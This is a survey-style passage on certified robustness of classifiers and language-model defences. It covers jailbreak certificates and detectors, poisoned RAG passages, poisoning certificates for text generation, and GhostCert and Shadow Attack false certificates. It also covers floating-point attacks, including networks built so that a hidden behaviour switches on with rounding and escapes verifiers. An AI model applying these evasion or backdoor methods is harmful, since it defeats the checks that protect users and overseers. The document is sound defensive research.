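Cheng and colleagues' certificate relies on sampled votes and holds with 99.9% confidence, although they call it deterministic. It also assumes that the attacker cannot change the template. Their threat model includes insertions and deletions, but the proof covers only substitutions in a message of fixed length. A suffix attack adds tokens, so the certificate would not cover it even if the formula were corrected. The proof applies to the verdict to refuse or comply, but not to the text that follows.

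### Small shifts in embedding space

*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026) measures perturbations in embedding space. A state-space model reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary called the state. At each step, it multiplies the state by a matrix and adds the new token's contribution. The certified model is a small linear classifier that detects toxic comments and has eight numbers in its state. The paper uses interval bounds to track how far the state can move, and certifies a comment if its score cannot change sign.

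The radius δ is the largest shift allowed in any coordinate of any token's embedding, and all the tokens may shift at once. The certified shares below are percentages of the correctly labeled comments, not of all comments, so they are not certified accuracies. The constrained version is trained with a penalty that keeps the norm of A (its largest row sum of absolute values) just below 1.

| δ | Constrained (norm 0.999) | Unconstrained (norm 1.091) |
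|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 59.2% | 41.0% |
| 0.0002 | 48.6% | 31.0% |
| 0.0005 | 36.9% | 9.7% |
| 0.001 | 25.7% | 0.3% |
| 0.002 | 12.7% | 0.0% |

Each step multiplies the existing uncertainty by at most the norm before the next token adds more. Over 64 tokens, the bound on the total uncertainty is about 62 times one token's contribution when the norm is 0.999, and about 2,900 times when it is 1.091.

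Thapliyal compared these shifts with the distances between word embeddings. A shift of 0.0001 is well below the average distance between a word and the same word with a letter missing, and a shift of 0.001 reaches only the closest synonyms. The certificates therefore cover hardly any real edits.

Thapliyal describes the intervals as exact because the model is linear, but even in a linear model they can miss cancellations between steps, as they did in the two-neuron network, so some of the undecided comments may be robust. The score is a weighted sum of the embedding values, so a program could calculate its exact range by adding up the absolute values of the weights.

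The jailbreak detector in the paper's title is a separate, nonlinear network, and the proof does not apply to it. It flagged every test prompt from six families of known attacks. An attack limited to small shifts in embedding space lowered the detector's average score only from 3.681 to 3.675. But an attack that used the network's gradients to replace whole words got every direct request past the detector.

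### Altered documents

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which adds retrieved documents to the prompt before the model answers. An attacker who can plant or edit a document can influence the answer without changing the user's question. The natural measure of perturbation size is the number of corrupted passages.

Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, measured the effect of corrupted passages on a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. The fooled rate was 35.7% with one corrupted passage, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three. With none it was 0.4%, although the model never adopted a false claim in those cases. An earlier version of the experiment had a programming error that put one corrupted passage into the baseline, which was meant to have none, and Fasolino withdrew a published ranking of attack methods.

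RobustRAG, a defence from 2024, certifies answers with what *With Argus Eyes* (2026) calls an isolate-then-aggregate strategy. The model processes each passage separately and the program combines the results, so a corrupted passage cannot affect how the model reads the others. In a simplified version with ten passages, the program returns the most common short answer. If nine passages lead to "Everest" and one to "K2", an attacker who switches three of the nine to "K2" still leaves "Everest" ahead by six to four, while switching four produces a tie. This certificate covers the generated answer itself, but the model must run once for each passage.

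Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, reduce that cost by combining the passages before the model runs. The program forms every subset of n passages from the K it retrieved, represents each subset by its embeddings and looks for the smallest ball that contains more than half of them. It then passes on an average of the passages in the subset at the centre. The method requires most subsets to be clean when ε passages are corrupted:

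C(K − ε, n) > ½ × C(K, n)

The ablation count works the same way for passages as for tokens. Eight passages form 56 subsets of three. One corrupted passage leaves 35 of those subsets clean, but two leave only 20, fewer than half, so the method tolerates one corrupted passage.

In one test with 20% of the passages poisoned, Tan and colleagues report 71% accuracy and an attack success rate of 1%. Their theorem does not certify either figure, because it limits only how far the combined embedding can move, and the proof does not show that a small movement leaves the answer unchanged. In the version that the program computes, the limit is three times an estimated radius. The distance is an angle, which cannot exceed 180°, so the limit is uninformative once the estimated radius reaches 60°.

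Certificates for the generated words exist for a different attacker, one who corrupts training data. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) calculates how many training examples an attacker would have to alter to change a given token, and extends the guarantee to whole phrases. The method trains models on separate parts of the data and combines their votes, so each altered example affects only a limited part of the vote. It also lowered the success rate of practical attacks from 40–48% to below 6%. The guarantee assumes a fixed prompt, so it does not cover an attacker who rewrites the prompt.

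## A certified classifier in use: what the proof leaves open

Researchers measure certified accuracy on unaltered test images with known labels. In use, a classifier receives images of unknown origin, with no correct label to check against. Suppose a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.5 labels a photograph "gibbon" with a certified ℓ2 radius of 1.16. The user probably wants to know whether the animal is a gibbon and whether somebody has altered the picture.

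### What a radius establishes about a received image

If an attacker changed the photograph by less than 1.16, the original lies inside the certified ball, so the classifier would have labelled it "gibbon" too. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* states this result as the theorem that an input with a certificate is not an adversarial example. The theorem assumes that the attacker stays within the radius, and it proves only that the original would have had the same label. If the original showed a panda that the classifier already mistook for a gibbon, the label is wrong even though the certificate is valid.

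Certified accuracy counts only correctly labelled images, so it does not measure how often this happens. AD-CERT's CIFAR-10 network for perturbations of 8/255 has a certified accuracy of 35.84% and mislabels 46.31% of the unaltered test images. A verifier could probably certify many of the mislabelled images too, since training made the network's bounds tight. If it certified all of them, more than half of its certificates would accompany wrong labels. An operator can estimate the real share in advance by also running the verifier on the mislabelled test images.

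A system can also reject every input that lacks a certificate at some chosen radius, or pass it to a person. Attackers can exploit this, because a small change may remove a certificate. In a Lipschitz network, moving an image by r can lower its certified radius by up to r. An image with a radius of 50/255 may therefore lose its certificate at 36/255 after a change of just over 14/255, even though no change that small can alter its label. The original image needs a radius of 72/255 to guarantee that the system will still accept it and answer correctly after any attack of up to 36/255. In the BRONet network from the first section, 69.9% of the test images have a radius of at least 36/255, and 55.3% have a radius of at least 72/255.

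### False certificates from larger changes

An attacker who goes beyond the certified radius can look for an altered image that is certified for a wrong label. Suppose the original is certified as a panda within a radius of 0.40, and the altered image is certified as a gibbon within a radius of 1.23. The classifier gives each image only one label, so the certified balls around the two images cannot overlap, and the images must be at least 1.63 apart. Requiring a larger certified radius before accepting an image therefore forces the attacker to make a larger change, but it also rejects more unaltered images.

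*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) showed that such images are easy to find. Its Shadow Attack sets no limit on the size of the change but penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels and strong shifts in colour, so the result looks like a faint shadow over the picture. Against smoothed classifiers, the version that could alter each colour separately succeeded on every image for which the classifier gave an answer.

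| Dataset | Noise level σ | Mean radius, natural images | Mean radius, altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the false certificates have larger radii on average than the genuine ones, so an unusually small radius would not reveal the attack. On ImageNet, their radii are smaller on average at the two higher noise levels, perhaps because Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten target classes there to save computation.

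Deterministic certificates are no better protected. For CIFAR-10 networks trained with interval and linear bounds at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, about 33% of the altered images were certified with a wrong label, while about 28% of natural images were certified with the right one. The results at 2/255 are unclear because the paper's table implies a success rate of nearly one half, but its text gives roughly 15%.

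The changes in the Shadow Attack are large, with ℓ2 sizes of about 13 in two ImageNet examples. In *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, Vo, Haq and colleagues (2025) asked whether much smaller changes would work. Their attack, GhostCert, alters only the regions of the picture on which the classifier relies most, and adjusts them until the classifier gives the noisy copies the same wrong label. They allowed ℓ2 sizes from 2 to 10. Spread evenly over a 224×224 photograph, changes of this size would shift each value by 1.3 to 6.6 brightness steps, but GhostCert concentrates them in a few regions, where the shift is larger.

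In one example, the original image had a certified radius of 0.40. A change of size 4 produced a false certificate with a radius of 1.23, while the Shadow Attack needed a change of 13.28 to reach 1.14. Vo and colleagues used 1,000 votes, which can certify a radius of at most 1.23 at σ = 0.5, so apparently every noisy copy of the altered image got the wrong label. More votes would have increased the false certificate's radius.

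The tests of GhostCert used 100 correctly classified ImageNet photographs for each defence and noise level. Against an ensemble of three smoothed networks with σ = 0.25, GhostCert succeeded on nearly all of them, compared with about 40% for the Shadow Attack. When the attacker had to obtain a certificate for one particular wrong class, GhostCert succeeded on over 80% and the Shadow Attack on just over 20%. DensePure, a form of denoised smoothing, was the most resistant defence, but at σ = 0.25 GhostCert still succeeded against it 30% to 100% of the time, depending on the size of the change to the image.

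Some of these successes may not be false certificates. In the paper's main text, a success is a misclassified image, but in the appendix it is any image no longer certified under its original label, which would include abstentions. Abstentions are common at small sizes. In the test with a chosen wrong class, a single smoothed network with σ = 0.5 abstained on 84% of the images after a change of size 2. The results with a chosen class don't have this problem, because only certificates for that class are counted. In a test of the ensemble at σ = 0.5 on only 20 images, this stricter rate was zero at size 2 and 30% at size 10.

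The evidence that people overlook the changes is also limited. In a user study, 74% of participants found GhostCert's images more natural than the Shadow Attack's at size 2, and about 60% did at sizes from 6 to 10. They compared two altered images, so the study does not show how often people would notice that an image had been altered.

Certificates can help an attacker who wants the smallest possible change to an input. A certified radius reveals a region with no adversarial examples, so the attacker can skip it when searching. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) introduced an attack that uses this information. The attack found the smallest adversarial example 74% more often than comparable attacks, and its median change was more than 10% smaller.

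Vo et al. and Ghiasi et al. both point out that the certificates are still correct, since the altered image is surrounded by images with the same label.

### When the computer rounds the numbers

A certificate can be wrong if the program does not compute what the proof assumes. Proofs use real numbers, but a computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after every operation. Standard 32-bit arithmetic cannot represent 16,777,217, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 leaves it unchanged. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0, but doing the subtraction before adding 1 gives 1. A neural network adds up long lists of numbers, and the order in which it adds them depends on the processor, the software and even how many images it processes at once.

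Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, looked for adversarial examples just inside computed radii. If rounding makes the computed radius slightly too large, the shell between the true and computed radii can contain images that the classifier labels differently. To find them, Jin and colleagues moved the original image straight towards the decision boundary and then tried thousands of neighbouring floating-point values.

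The weaker of the two definitions of success measures the size of the change with ordinary rounded arithmetic, and the stricter one uses an upper limit on its exact size. A sound certificate should allow no successes under the stricter definition.

| Classifier | Success, rounded size | Success, exact size |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers | about 50% | about 5% |
| Linear classifiers for pairs of MNIST digits | up to 23.24% | up to 0.16% |
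| MNIST network with 100 hidden neurons, complete verifier | 15.83% | not tested |
| Smoothed MNIST classifier | up to 21.11% | not tested |

The large drop for linear classifiers suggests that many successes under the weaker definition come from a rounding error in the size of the attack, and the altered image may lie just outside the radius. The figures for the network and the smoothed classifier might shrink in the same way.

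The errors range from about 10⁻¹³ to 10³. The largest comes from an artificial classifier whose inputs are all 3.3 billion. The radius there is above 10¹⁶, so the relative error is less than one part in a trillion. For ordinary images the shell is extremely thin, and an attacker who can submit only 8-bit images, in which brightness comes in whole steps, will rarely find one inside it.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked Tjeng and colleagues' complete verifier. They dimmed each test image until the verifier could only just prove it robust, then made tiny random changes to the worst image in the perturbation ball. Across MNIST and CIFAR-10 and five ways of computing the network, they refuted the verifier's claim of robustness in 82 of 320 cases. One fast method of computing convolutions, with larger rounding errors than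 the others, accounted for 32 of the 82.

The same trick did not work on CROWN, a looser verifier, because CROWN could not prove any of the dimmed images robust. The slack in its bounds was large enough to cover the rounding errors. But Jia and Rinard also built a network specifically to exploit CROWN, and found adversarial examples for it under all five methods of computation.

A malicious designer can make the effect of rounding on a network as large as they like. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, added neurons to an MNIST classifier to switch a hidden behaviour on or off depending on how the computer rounds. These neurons compute sums like the one above, whose results depend on the precision or the order of the additions. One network was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, running on a graphics processor,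 was 0.11% accurate when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten at a time.

Szász and colleagues tested ten verifier set-ups, including three versions of β-CROWN, a component of the verifier that wins VNN-COMP. All ten missed the hidden behaviour in the network that responds to precision. They also missed it in a network designed to respond to rare orders of addition, although none of the eight computing environments in the study triggered that network's behaviour. The result matters most to someone who accepts a network from an untrusted supplier because a verifier has approved it. It does not suggest that an honestly trained network will behave so differently from one computer to another.

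### Repairs for rounding errors

Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius proves nothing unless someone has bounded the error. Jin and colleagues report that it is easy to construct a linear classifier that has adversarial examples within the radius even after subtracting 0.1 from it.

They propose interval arithmetic with outward rounding. The program rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, and reports the lower bound on the radius. On random linear classifiers, this reduced their attack's success rate to zero under both definitions. They did not test the repair on neural networks.

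Even if the verifier rounds outward, its certificate may not hold for a deployed network that adds numbers in a different order. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are valid for a deployed network if the verifier computes them with the same order and precision of operations as the network. If the order can vary, the verifier has to find the order that gives the lowest output, a problem the researchers suspect is NP-hard. A practical guarantee would therefore need a fixed computing environment, and the certificate would apply only there.

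Whole numbers avoid the problem because adding them gives the same result in any order, as long as they stay within the computer's range. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and internal values to multiples of fixed steps, large enough that the program can round away every error. Binarised networks are the extreme case of this approach. Exact fractions would also work, but both the verifier and the deployed network would have to use them, and Jia and Rinard expect that to be too slow.

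The proof for smoothing also requires the noisy copies of two nearby images to overlap. But when a computer adds noise to pixel values of 0.30 and 0.31, the sums can have different patterns in their last digits, and a base classifier could in theory use those patterns to tell the two images apart.

For 8-bit images, one solution is to measure brightness in whole steps and round each noise value to a whole number before adding it. Because the pixel values are already whole numbers, the result is the same as adding exact noise and rounding afterwards. The rounding then counts as part of the base classifier, like the denoiser in denoised smoothing, so the theorem still holds. Voráček and Hein proposed sound smoothing for such images in 2022. The program must still draw the rounded noise with the right probabilities, and the base classifier must behave the same way in use as it did during certification.

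### The dispute over practical value

Cullen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that certificates may give false assurance. Attackers do not have to stay within the certified norm and radius, and users do not know the true label. Users therefore cannot tell from a certificate whether an input is clean or altered, or whether the answer is right or wrong, which the paper calls the "paradox of detection without distinction". Cullen and colleagues add that practitioners lack clear criteria for choosing between certification schemes, and that the word "guaranteed" encourages users to expect more than the proof establishes.

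*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* answered several of these points two years earlier. It acknowledges that real attackers are not confined to a norm ball, but treats robustness inside one as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses, because a classifier that fails on an invisible change is unsafe, whatever else it can withstand. It also defends norm balls as a practical choice, since nobody can formally define "looks the same to a person", and if a second network judges the similarity, an attacker can fool that network too.

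The two papers are mathematically consistent. The earlier one proves that a certified input is not an adversarial example if the attacker stays within the radius, and the later one shows that this guarantee does not follow without that assumption. Their positions on security are also compatible, since a minimum requirement can be necessary without being sufficient. They differ on whether meeting the requirement is worth the drawbacks and whether users will mistake it for full protection.

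For most ImageNet photographs, present certificates do not cover a change as small as the one in the original panda attack, which made the problem famous. That change has an ℓ2 size of 2.7, and at that radius even the denoised classifier of Hedayatnia and colleagues certifies only about a third of its test images.

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* predicts that the accuracy lost to certification will shrink. It cites a theorem that applies when images of different classes are always at least twice the perturbation radius apart. In that case, there is an accurate and robust function whose margin divided by its Lipschitz constant equals the distance to the decision boundary, so its certificates would not understate its robustness. However, the theorem does not say how to train such a network, and approximating the function takes more network capacity than robustness alone requires.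 Kai Hu and Matt Fredrikson, who co-wrote the paper, later helped to build LipNeXt. At the small radius of 36/255, even the largest LipNeXt model's certified accuracy on ImageNet is 16 points below its clean accuracy, so the loss is still large in practice.

The other main argument for certificates, that they end the cycle in which each new defence falls to a new attack, holds only inside the certified ball and only if the implementation is sound. GhostCert works outside the ball, and the rounding attacks exploit the implementation. Certificates for rotations and patches protect against other kinds of change, but an attacker can exceed their limits as well.

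Certificates are more useful for judging a classifier as a whole than for judging a single answer. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* treats certified accuracy as a lower bound in use, assuming that the original inputs come from the same source as the test images and that no permitted change alters the true class. Under these assumptions, an operator can compare two classifiers by certified accuracy before deployment, without knowing the true label of any later input. The objection by Cullen and colleagues is strongest when a user sees a radius beside a label and takes the radius as a measure of how much to trust that label.

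The protection the figure offers depends on what attackers can do. The guarantee is strong if a sensor or file format limits their changes to the size the certificate assumes. But attackers who can submit any picture can make changes larger than the radius, so the certificate rules out only the smallest attacks.

Adoption has been slow. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* acknowledged in 2023 that certified defences "are not widely adopted" and that companies were deploying models known to be vulnerable. In 2025, Cullen and colleagues wrote that such techniques still faced significant challenges before they could be meaningfully deployed.
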